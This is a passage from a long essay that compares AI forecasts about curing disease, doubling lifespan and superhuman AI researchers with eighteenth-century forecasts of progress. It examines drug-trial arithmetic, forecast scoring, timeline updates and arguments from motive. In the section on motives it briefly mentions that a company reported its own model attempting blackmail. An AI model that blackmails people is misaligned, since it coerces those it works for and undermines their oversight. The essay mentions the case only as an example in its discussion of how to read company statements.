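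Curing diseases one at a time can't double lifespan either. After the age of 50, the yearly risk of death rises by 7–10% with each year of age in McCarthy and Wang's Swedish data. At 9%, it doubles about every eight years. A treatment that halved everyone's risk would therefore give a 68-year-old the risk of a 60-year-old and add about eight years of life.

| Cut in the risk of death at every age after 50 | Years added |
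|---|---|
| 25%, roughly the effect of ending all cancer | 3 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 90% | 26 |
| 99.7% | 66 |

People in the longest-lived countries live about 84 years on average, so only the last row reaches 150. Amodei says that a doubling needs something else, slowing the ageing process. By the same rule, if a 50-year-old's risk of dying is 1 in 400 a year, the risk would have to double every 32 years of age instead of every eight for the most common age at death to be 150.

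Amodei has some evidence that ageing can be slowed. He points to turtles that live for 200 years and to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%. But longer-lived species seem to respond less to such treatments. Cutting calories lengthens the lives of rats a great deal, but only one of two long studies in rhesus monkeys found that it lengthened theirs. Amodei himself notes that people might double the human lifespan within ten years and not know it, since someone who is 80 when the treatment arrives can't confirm it for another 70 years.

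Demis Hassabis made a narrower claim on American television in April 2025, that the end of disease might be within reach in the next decade or so. Even if that came true, people would presumably still die of old age, much as Condorcet imagined.

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the speed of research but not lifespan. Based on a review of published cases, it estimates that AI now speeds up research about twofold, and could in future speed up laboratory work by up to 25-fold and thinking and writing by up to 100-fold. Eight senior researchers consulted for the paper found the large figures plausible for writing and publishing papers, where patients would notice a speed-up least, but doubted them for designing and running experiments.

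### Seventeen years to make a drug

Testing a drug in people takes up most of its development time. Phase 1 checks safety in a small group, Phase 2 looks for a benefit and the right dose, and Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or the usual treatment in a large group. The average lengths of the last four stages below come from an industry analysis of trials from 2011 to 2020. Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate that finding a candidate drug takes five to six years or more. The year for animal safety tests is a rough estimate.

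| Stage | Usual length, in years | With the search ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| Animal safety tests | 1 | 1 |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Total | 17 | 12 |

The formula for the slowest necessary part gives a total speed-up of 1.4, or only 1.5 if AI found candidates instantly. A drug that AI designed on the day powerful AI arrived would still reach patients eleven and a half years later, after Amodei's period had ended. His forecast for medicine therefore depends far more on shorter trials than on faster discovery.

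Designing a vaccine can take a small part of the time needed to develop it. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise it until December.

### Can trials be shorter?

Amodei answers that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The mathematics supports him, since a larger effect can be shown with fewer patients. Suppose that half of all patients with some disease die within a year. To show reliably that a drug cuts this share to 45%, researchers need about 1,560 patients in each group. If the drug cuts it to 10%, they need about 20. Pfizer's Covid vaccine had a similarly large effect. Of the first 170 volunteers who fell ill in its trial, 162 had received the placebo.

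Some very effective drugs have reached approval quickly. Doctors first gave patients imatinib, a pill for one form of leukaemia, in June 1998, and American regulators approved it in May 2001. If each round of trying a drug, learning from it and trying a better one took three years, Amodei's 5 to 10 years would allow one to three rounds. He expects a round to take about one year, which would allow five to ten.

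Much of the usual time also goes to things other than biology. A Phase 2 patient often takes the drug for a few months, and the rest of the 3.6 years is spent recruiting patients, analysing results, raising money and deciding what to do next. AI could help with nearly all of that.

Small trials can miss serious side effects, which the arithmetic above leaves out. If none of 20 treated patients suffers a serious side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 14%. Someone with a deadly cancer may accept that risk, but a healthy 50-year-old who wants to age more slowly should not. The drugs that matter most for doubling lifespan therefore need the largest and longest trials.

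Researchers could avoid the wait by measuring something that changes sooner than death, but such measures can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which predicted sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a later placebo-controlled trial, which researchers ended ahead of schedule in 1989, 7.7% of the treated patients had died, against 3.0% of those on placebo. Amodei asks for measures of ageing that would not mislead in this way, and nobody has yet found one.

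His other answer is to run many trials at once. About 8% of drugs that enter Phase 1 eventually win approval, so a company that tested 28 independent candidates side by side would have a 90% chance of at least one success in the time one drug takes. This works when failures are independent, but when researchers misunderstand a disease, the candidates fail together. Between 2002 and 2012, companies tested 244 compounds against Alzheimer's, and one was approved. Parallel trials also need many patients at once, and most adults with cancer never join a trial.

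### Where AI medicine stands

The drug furthest along is rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to attack and to design the molecule, and had a candidate after 18 months, in early 2021. Its Phase 2a trial gave 71 patients in China one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on placebo. That is encouraging, since the drugs now in use only slow the decline, but each group had fewer than 20 people and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped.

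Insilico announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received the drug in Phase 3. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. The whole programme would then have lasted ten or eleven years, compared with about fourteen or fifteen without the faster start. That is a speed-up of about 1.4, which matches the figure in the table. Treatment in Phase 2a lasted 12 weeks, a small part of the three years between the start of that trial and the start of Phase 3.

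Other companies use AI to find new uses for old drugs. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes how Recursion's platform, which combines robotic experiments with AI, led to a treatment for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease that fills the bowel with polyps and very often leads to cancer. No drug is approved for it, and patients usually have the colon removed. The treatment is in Phase 1b and 2 trials, and early patients' polyps shrank. But in 2025 Recursion dropped another drug, for a disease of the brain's blood vessels, when longer treatment failed to confirm promising early results. AI has also revived the search for antibiotics. Programs that screen millions of molecules have found some that kill bacteria in new ways.

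The most-cited count of success rates for AI-discovered drugs comes from a 2024 study by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues. In Phase 1, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded, well above the usual rate of about half. In Phase 2, where a drug first has to help patients, 4 of 10 succeeded, against a usual rate of about 3 in 10. With so few drugs, the true Phase 2 rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. If both observed rates held and Phase 3 went as usual, about 18% of AI-discovered drugs entering trials would win approval, compared with the usual 8%. Companies would get more than twice as many medicines from the same number of trials, though each medicine would take as long as before.

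That gain would reverse a trend that Hebenstreit and colleagues mention, "Eroom's Law", named by spelling "Moore" backwards in the computer industry's Moore's Law. From 1950 to about 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved roughly every nine years, although biologists knew more each year.

Drugs against ageing are at a much earlier stage. *Network-driven discovery of repurposable drugs targeting hallmarks of aging* (2025) lists 17 drugs in human trials for healthy longevity, including the diabetes drug metformin, and 11 compounds that lengthen the lives of mice. The paper's program, which picks out such drugs from their effects on networks of genes, found 14 of the 17 and 10 of the 11, counting marginal hits. Finding drugs that researchers already suspected is easier than predicting new ones. Only three compounds are on both lists, and no trial has yet shown that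 any of the 17 makes people live longer.

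## How soon: the dates of the forecasts

Amodei expects the medical advances he forecasts within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of powerful AI. Condorcet hoped for many of the same cures but set no date, and he wrote of "the immensity of ages" when discussing longer life. He and Godwin expected only political change soon, though people often remember them as believing that perfection was near. They placed changes in the human body, and any general shortage of food, in a future too distant to date.

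### What they expected soon

Condorcet thought the American colonies would "shortly" become independent, and most of them did so within about thirty years. He also expected the Dutch spice monopoly to end soon, because planters in French and English colonies were already growing spices. In 1796 British forces seized the Moluccas, the islands where the Dutch grew cloves and nutmeg. They shipped young trees to British colonies. The Dutch East India Company closed at the end of 1799.

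In other cases he expected change much too soon. He saw signs of a "speedy" downfall of the religions of the East, but Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism together have more than three billion followers today. He believed that every enlightened mind in Europe already held the principles of the French constitution, and that tyrants and priests could not keep those principles from the poor. By 1815 kings were back on the thrones of France, Spain and Naples.

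His forecasts about population and the body have a different time scale. He called the point at which the population might outgrow its food supply "very remote", and he wouldn't say whether it must ever come. The last question he raised was whether people could inherit better minds, and he offered only conjectures about it.

Godwin looked even further ahead. He wrote in *Political Justice* that "myriads of centuries" of growing population might pass before the earth was full, and even one myriad of centuries is a million years. But in 1820 he thought that farmers could feed thirty times the population at the time. A population growing at half a per cent a year, roughly the world's rate around 1800, would reach that size in about 700 years. Malthus therefore had good reason to attack Godwin's date, which was too late by a factor of more than a thousand. Godwin was more careful about health.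 He did not promise "early or complete success" for the remedies in his *Political Justice* appendix, and thought they would be useful even if they only made people more vigorous.

### Franklin's thousand years and Price's prophecy

Godwin opened that appendix with a saying of Benjamin Franklin's, that mind would "one day" become omnipotent over matter. Godwin had heard it from Richard Price, a dissenting minister and a friend of Franklin's. Franklin himself had once given a timescale for a similar idea. In *To Joseph Priestly* (1780), a letter to the chemist and minister Joseph Priestley, he wrote that nobody could imagine how far human power over matter might go in a thousand years. People might learn to remove the weight of large masses to move them easily. Farms might double their produce with less labour, and medicine might prevent or cure every disease, even old age. Franklin wished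 that morals were improving as fast.

Some of what Franklin forecast took far less than a thousand years. In November 1783 he watched a balloon carry two men over Paris, although a balloon lifts a load without removing its weight. English farmers now harvest about seven times as much wheat per hectare as farmers in Shropshire and Cheshire did in 1820, with far fewer workers. People still grow old, and about 750 years of Franklin's thousand remain.

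Price took his timetable from the Bible. In his sermon *The Evidence for a Future Period of Improvement* (1787), he quoted the prophecy that the holy city, which he took to mean the Christian church, would be trodden under foot for 1,260 years. Christ would then reign for a thousand years, which Price took to mean a long age of truth and righteousness. He also argued, without relying on scripture, that "it is the nature of improvement to increase itself", because each advance makes people more capable of the next, and he knew of no limit to the process. Condorcet made the same two claims six years later. Price still expected progress to be slow, since ages of barbarism had interrupted it before, and he warned his listeners against impatience.

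Forecasts based on a period of 1,260 years gave different dates depending on when the count began. In private notes, Isaac Newton began in the year 800 and arrived at 2060. Interpreters who began in 606 arrived at 1866. Priestley thought the time was near. In a sermon in February 1794, he took the fall of the French monarchy as a sign that the upheavals foretold in the Bible had begun.

### What a date makes possible

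Events can't prove an undated forecast wrong, though they can make the reasoning behind it look better or worse. If someone says that medicine will one day end all contagious disease, a new epidemic doesn't refute the forecast, because that day may still come.

Amodei's 5 to 10 years has no fixed dates, because the period starts when powerful AI arrives, and people could argue for years about whether it has. To make the forecast testable, he would have to say in advance what evidence would show that powerful AI had arrived.

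Forecasters often score dated predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave AI on average a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave it 8.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, so the two averages score about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than a forecast of 50%. One event is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event correctly given a 2% chance still happens one time in fifty, but luck tends to even out over many forecasts.

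### Too fast and too slow

One of the earliest large tests began in 1967, when Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had experts grade the list, and they judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. The record of one field was therefore a poor guide to the others, as it had been for mathematics and medicine in Malthus's century.

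A forecaster's score also depends on who does the grading. Kurzweil made 147 predictions for 2009 in a book published in 1999, and by his own count 86% of them were correct. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Sigmoids behaving badly*, had volunteers grade the book's 2009 predictions separately, and they rated only about 42% true or weakly true. Much of the gap probably comes from technologies that existed by 2009 but were not widely used. Volunteers later graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and only about a quarter passed, so his twenty-year predictions did worse than his ten-year ones.

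Early AI researchers were far too optimistic. The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists a 1958 forecast by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which in fact took 39. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build his ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. But the archive collects only failures and forecasts that are still open, so it can't show how often forecasters are wrong.

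AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 forecasts, 5 of which had come due by August 2026. The forecast of an Olympiad gold medal was correct, and the other four gave dates that were too early. These included Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code also missed its date, but Claude was writing close to that share of Anthropic's code by the middle of 2026. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most.

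Most other forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress instead. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. As a member of LEAP, an expert panel on AI progress, he had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

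In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. The computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Todd himself had given such a breakthrough a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

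Todd attributes part of his error to a mistake about scales. When a benchmark score keeps doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees 2% become 4% and keeps adding two points per period expects 10% after three more periods, but doubling gives 32%.

He concludes that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic and that most others were not. What the executives promised in six months usually took six to eighteen.

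Forecasts of test scores have therefore mostly been too slow, while many of the boldest forecasts about jobs have been too fast. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. An AI can take a test on the day its developers finish training it, but a hospital has to change how it works before it needs fewer radiologists. AI companies' revenue has grown sooner because customers can buy AI without reorganising much. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

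### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, presented a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They made many of its details precise enough to check. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but thought the total probability would reach 50% somewhat later. The two dates can be years apart. For example, a forecaster who gives 20% to 2027, 17% to 2028, 14% to 2029 and smaller shares to each later year considers 2027 the most likely year but reaches 50% only at the end of 2029.

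In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual change in each measure with the change the scenario predicted. They put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI repairs real software, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. Most of the predictions without numbers were on time, including one that AI agents would impress people but struggle to attract many users.

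The two men graded their own predictions, though they published a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction and its result. They averaged the results by category to get their total, while a simple average over all the predictions gives 75%. One of their graphs had contained an error, so the length of coding tasks that AI can do was growing at either 66% or 104% of the predicted pace, depending on which version of the curve one uses.

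At 65% of the scenario's pace, its 2027 events would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. Preliminary figures in July 2026 raised the estimate to about 75%, which moves those events to between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028. The scenario was too fast overall, but more accurate than most expert forecasts. It was too slow in one respect, since its largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

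### How the dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, updates its forecasts every few months. It has two main milestones. The first is an AI so useful that a company would dismiss all its human programmers rather than give it up. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which would let a company do better with AI alone than with the world's best researchers and no AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
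|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI worth more than all human programmers | Kokotajlo: even odds by late 2029. Lifland: early 2030s |
| April 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo: even odds by mid-2028. Lifland: sooner by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | All the update's authors: likely during 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the April change. By August the group had decided that METR's task lengths were a poor basis for dates, because nobody knows what length would show that AI can replace programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) instead measure how much AI speeds programmers up. They subtract one from that figure, so that work going 1.5 times as fast counts as 0.5, and estimate how quickly the result doubles. Their dates hardly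 changed with the new method.

Three months later the forecasts changed a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's study of Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining staffing, computing power and internal test results and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (80% of a doubling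 on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74). Their most aggressive model in August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They then forecast the date in several ways. The runs of their model that match the 1.7 give even odds by February 2027. Extending the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing research ideas, with no further acceleration, gives July or September. Extending the speed-ups reported by staff gives mid-2028.

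These dates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own reports. February 2027 deserves the least weight, since it comes from a model whose predictions had just proved wrong, and the group could not say with confidence why. The simpler methods don't have that problem and still point to 2027 or 2028.

The evidence from METR also has gaps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. At 1.4, AI's share by the same arithmetic would be about 1.3, which is less unlikely under the August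 model. Most of the tests also have clear answers, so the results may not carry over to messier real-world work.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports on experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He thinks much of the change in November came from people responding to evidence they should have accepted months earlier. He also warns that small errors in estimating acceleration can move a forecast date a long way.

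At the end of 2027 people will be able to score these forecasts, but the result will be only weak evidence about which was better. If the AI arrives, a forecaster who said 60% scores 0.16 and one who said 45% scores 0.30, where lower is better. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.36 and 0.20. If companies or governments slow development, the November forecast will not be tested, because it assumed that they would not.

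### Four forecasts to check by 2030

Four claims about disease and abundance should be testable by the end of 2030, or nearly so.

1. **Rentosertib.** If the Phase 3 trial of Insilico's lung drug keeps to its lead investigator's schedule, approval will come between September 2029 and September 2030. Regulators publish their approvals, so checking is easy. The trial results will show more, because they will reveal whether patients on the drug keep more of their lung capacity than those on placebo.

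2. **Longer life.** The early end of the range that Amodei gave at Davos for doubling the human lifespan is January 2030. Nobody will have lived to 150 by then, but people can check whether any controlled trial has found that a drug against ageing lowers deaths from several causes at once. If none has, the early date has failed, and 2035 will look very hard to meet, given how long trials take.

3. **Hunger.** In 2025 United Nations agencies projected that 512 million people would be undernourished in 2030, down from 673 million in 2024. A straight line between those figures gives about 539 million for 2029, and the agencies should publish their estimate for that year in 2030. A number far below 539 million would be some evidence that abundance is reaching the poor, although a good harvest or the end of a war could have the same effect.

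4. **Energy.** In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman forecast that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He gave no figure, but if the phrase means ten times as much electricity by 2040 as in 2030, generation would have to grow by 26% a year. It grew by about 4% in 2024. National statistics for 2030 will show whether growth has begun to pick up, and orders for turbines, solar panels and grid equipment should show it sooner.

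## Judging a forecast by the forecaster's motives

Nobody can check a forecast about 2030 until 2030, so people often judge the forecaster instead. They say he expects a cure for ageing because he fears death, or predicts disaster to sell books. Rejecting a forecast because of the forecaster's motives is a form of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a claim's origin as evidence about its truth.

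The writer C. S. Lewis explained the mistake with an example in the 1940s. A man adds up his bank accounts and concludes that he has plenty of money. You may suspect him of wishful thinking, but you can't learn his balance by studying his character. You have to do the sum yourself. If he got it wrong, you can then ask whether wishful thinking was the cause.

The example works because anyone can do the sum. If the man keeps his accounts secret, his honesty and his reasons for boasting matter a great deal, because there is little other evidence.

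### Malthus on the soul, Hazlitt on Malthus

In the heading of his first chapter, Malthus saw little prospect of settling the question of human perfectibility, because of "the enmity of the opposing parties". He complained there that defenders of the existing order accused reformers of scheming for power, while reformers accused the defenders of profiting from abuses.

Malthus then used a motive to explain his opponents' views himself. At the end of his chapter on long life, he called the conjectures of Godwin and Condorcet a curious instance of "the longing of the soul after immortality". Both men had rejected the Christian promise of eternal life and philosophers' arguments from nature for an afterlife. But he thought the idea suits the human mind so well that they could not bear to leave it out, so they invented an immortality on earth. He also considered their version unjust, because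 all the great and virtuous people of the past would stay dead and only those lucky enough to be alive at the right time would live for ever.

The explanation follows a full argument from evidence that would be just as strong without it. It also explains a belief that neither Condorcet nor Godwin quite held. Condorcet had written that people would not become immortal, and Godwin had called talk of absolute immortality idle.

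Malthus was also less strict about his own hopes. He had said that a conjecture with no basis in past experience was worth no more than the announcements of Richard Brothers, a self-proclaimed prophet who ended up in an asylum. But he wrote about the afterlife that "we must necessarily quit this rule". He reasoned that immortality on earth contradicts everything people have observed, while the resurrection of the soul is only beyond what they can observe, and is no stranger than an oak growing from an acorn. He admitted the "prodigious difference" that people have seen oaks grow but have never seen a resurrection.

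A hostile reader could easily explain Malthus's forecast by his motives too. He was a clergyman, and he ended the *Essay* by arguing that God uses hardship to awaken the human mind, so a world without want would have conflicted with his theology. That explanation may be true, but it has no bearing on how much food land can produce.

William Hazlitt, an essayist who sympathised with Godwin and the French Revolution, looked for motives mainly among Malthus's readers. In his 1807 reply to the *Essay* and in later writings, he argued that Malthus succeeded because his argument reassured people who feared reform. Reformers had told the rich that unjust institutions kept the poor in misery, but Malthus blamed a law of nature and said that relief for the poor would only produce more poor people, so the rich could oppose reform with a clear conscience.

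It is plausible that Malthus's book sold because the rich welcomed it. Godwin's *Political Justice* made him famous in 1793 and was out of favour by 1801, and in those eight years the public mood had changed far more than the strength of his arguments. But a book that the rich welcome can still be correct, so Hazlitt also attacked Malthus's argument. He pointed out that wheat multiplies faster than people do, since one bushel will sow a field, and that field will provide seed for twenty more. Food can therefore grow geometrically until the land runs out. This is a good objection to Malthus's claim that population grows geometrically and food only arithmetically, although he could answer that the land does run out. Readers can assess the objection without knowing what either man wanted.

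### Is progress a religion in disguise?

In the twentieth century, scholars turned Malthus's remark about the soul into a theory of the whole Enlightenment. The American historian Carl Becker, in *The heavenly city of the eighteenth-century philosophers* (1932), argued that Voltaire, Hume and Diderot still lived in a medieval world. Augustine, a bishop of the late Roman Empire, had described a heavenly city where the saved would live with God. Becker thought the Enlightenment writers demolished this city "only to rebuild it with more up-to-date materials", with nature in place of God and the gratitude of later generations in place of heaven. The end of Condorcet's *Sketch* gives him some support, since the persecuted philosopher there takes refuge in an "Elysium", the paradise of the ancient Greeks, created by his own reason.

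Becker also drew conclusions from the writers' tone. In a passage quoted in First Things' *We Were Never Modern*, he said that they denounced Christianity too much, "after the manner of those who are but half emancipated". This reasoning is hard to refute, because it can treat both fierce attacks on religion and respect for it as signs that a writer hasn't escaped it.

The historian Peter Gay replied in 1957 that Becker had mistaken shared words for shared ideas, an error he called "spurious persistence". Thomas Aquinas and David Hume both appealed to reason, for example, but Aquinas used it to support the doctrines of the Church and Hume to argue against believing in miracles. Gay also denied that the Enlightenment writers were naive. A 1964 review of his essays in The New York Review of Books quotes a passage he had drawn attention to, in which Condorcet wrote that recent centuries had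 done much for the human mind but "as yet almost nothing" for human happiness. The reviewer thought few people could go on accusing such writers of blind optimism.

In the passage, Condorcet recognizes the misery around him. But he ends by saying that the friend of humanity can find unmixed pleasure only by surrendering to "the sweet hopes of the future", which is close to what Becker meant by a heaven.

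Gay's own motives have since been examined. Coppola writes in *Enlightenolatry and the Promotion of Eighteenth-Century Studies in the United States* that readers embraced Gay's later history of the Enlightenment as a moderate, hopeful response to the radical politics of the 1960s. This helps explain the book's popularity, but finding out whether Hume and Aquinas meant the same thing by reason still requires reading them.

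A parallel dispute took place in Germany. The philosopher Karl Löwith argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that the modern belief in progress is a worldly version of eschatology, the Christian doctrine of how history will end. The ancient Greeks mostly saw history as a cycle of growth and decay, while Jews and Christians saw it as a single story leading to a final fulfilment. In Löwith's view, writers such as Condorcet kept the story but left out God. He thought the result was confused, because the modern mind sees "with one eye of faith and the other of reason".

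In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, Blumenberg (1983; first published in German in 1966) objected to the idea behind the word "secularisation". The word had once meant the state's seizure of Church property, and he thought that people who called progress secularised religion were treating it as stolen goods. To prove theft, they would have to identify the property, show that the Church rightfully owned it, and show that someone else took it, and he didn't think they could. In eschatology, God breaks into history from outside and ends it, whereas believers in progress expect a process they can already see at work to continue. For most of the Christian era, people also looked to the Last Judgement with more dread than hope.

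Blumenberg offered a different origin for the idea of progress. Astronomers found that their results became more accurate as they compared records covering longer periods, so they could see knowledge growing over many generations. In the seventeenth century, writers also stopped treating Greek and Roman literature as a standard that nobody could equal. Blumenberg conceded that Christianity had left behind a question about the meaning of history as a whole. Later philosophers felt obliged to answer it, and in doing so they stretched a modest idea about science far beyond its evidence.

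Richard Price fits neither account neatly. In his 1787 sermon he looked forward to the age promised in the Bible with hope and no dread, which counts against Blumenberg. But his argument that improvement feeds on itself does not depend on scripture, so a reader who rejects the prophecy can still accept or test the argument. Condorcet's claims can also be judged apart from their origins. He had a record to extrapolate from in astronomy, but much less of one for his claim that all history leads to truth, happiness and virtue. That makes the second claim weak, wherever he got the idea.

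### Prophets and salesmen

Critics of AI forecasts use both explanations, religion and self-interest. O'Sullivan (2025) combines them in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema. He observes that the "loudest prophets" of superintelligence are the people building it, and calls their warnings "politics masked as predictions". He argues that company heads talk about a future catastrophe to present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment, light regulation and power in few hands. Meanwhile, the public pays less attention to people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant algorithmic surveillance.

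Company interest poorly explains some of the best-known warnings, which come from people who gain nothing from AI sales. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and in 2025 he and Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. O'Sullivan's examples of misplaced attention also fit poorly with the charge that talk of doom leads to light regulation. One of them, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, placed its strictest duties on the developers of the largest models, though large companies can bear such duties more easily than small ones.

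The claim about attention can also be tested. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks from AI made people more worried about those risks, but no less worried about present harms. The experiments don't show how such warnings affect the way governments spend their time and money, which is the stronger half of O'Sullivan's complaint.

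Each side of the debate accuses the other of being religious without knowing it. Galluzzo describes the technological singularity as a secular form of an old wish to become divine, which he traces to the Gnostics, religious sects of the Roman Empire. He is partly answering the philosopher Ray Brassier, who defends the remaking of humanity through technology and dismisses his critics' talk of natural limits as a leftover from Christianity. Neither accusation helps anyone decide how long people can live. Ray Kurzweil, like Condorcet, was careful on that point. He wrote that after the singularity people would live as long as they want, which he noted is subtly different from living for ever.

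Amodei anticipated these charges in 2024, when he gave several reasons why he and Anthropic usually talked more about the risks of AI than its benefits. One was that companies that praise their own technology can sound like propagandists. He also thought it bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a financial phrase for promoting what you already own. He disliked hearing AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and thought it dangerous to see practical technical goals in religious terms.

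He deserves credit for raising the problem, but a disclaimer takes little effort, and his financial interest has grown since. His video for investors left out the condition that powerful AI must arrive first. He may have dropped it because he now thinks powerful AI is very near, or because investors prefer a simple promise. Either way, the sensible response is to judge the original forecast, including the condition.

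### What a motive is evidence of

Someone's motives affect how far we should trust their word. Suppose a listener gives a new drug a 20% chance of working, and an independent expert who has seen the unpublished data says it will work. If she would say so 90% of the time if the drug worked and 10% of the time if it didn't, the listener should raise the chance to about 69%. The head of the company says the same thing, but he would say it 90% of the time if the drug worked and 60% of the time if it didn't, so his word should raise the chance only to about 27%. If he would say it whether or not the drug worked, the chance should stay at 20%.

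The listener's estimate doesn't fall below the 20% he held before anybody spoke, and people who argue from motives usually get this wrong. Learning that a speaker has an interest can make his statement worthless as evidence, but it isn't evidence for the opposite.

A forecaster's motives matter more when readers have to take more on trust. Readers don't need to know why Levent Alpöge wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because several checking programs have accepted the proof he released in November 2026. They can't check Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of its research and development in the same way, because the company did the rating itself and kept the list of tasks private. Its interest in the result is a good reason to want outside assessments such as METR's.

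O'Sullivan's theory also makes company statements harder to interpret than he allows. Readers normally trust people more when they speak against their own interest, and a company that reports that its own model attempted blackmail seems to be doing that. But if frightening stories attract money just as hopeful ones do, the company has a motive to tell both, and readers can't use that motive to judge which of the stories is true.

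Motives also affect which forecasts people hear. If a hundred honest forecasters' dates for some breakthrough are spread evenly from 2027 to 2076, their average is the middle of the century. An investment conference invites the ten with the earliest dates, and its audience hears an average of 2029. A magazine that wants a reassuring article calls the ten with the latest dates, and its readers hear an average of 2074, though nobody has lied. Hazlitt made this kind of point about Malthus, and it is a good reason to look for surveys of whole groups instead of relying on whoever is quoted most.

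The same test applies to everyone. Optimists may own shares or fear death. People who warn of catastrophe may depend on donations that grow with public alarm, or may enjoy knowing a terrible secret. Sceptics may have spent a career on rival methods, or may take comfort in thinking their skills will keep their value. Sceptics may also want money and attention for other causes, as O'Sullivan openly does. Any of these motives is a reason to check the person's evidence more carefully, but not to judge the forecast without checking it.

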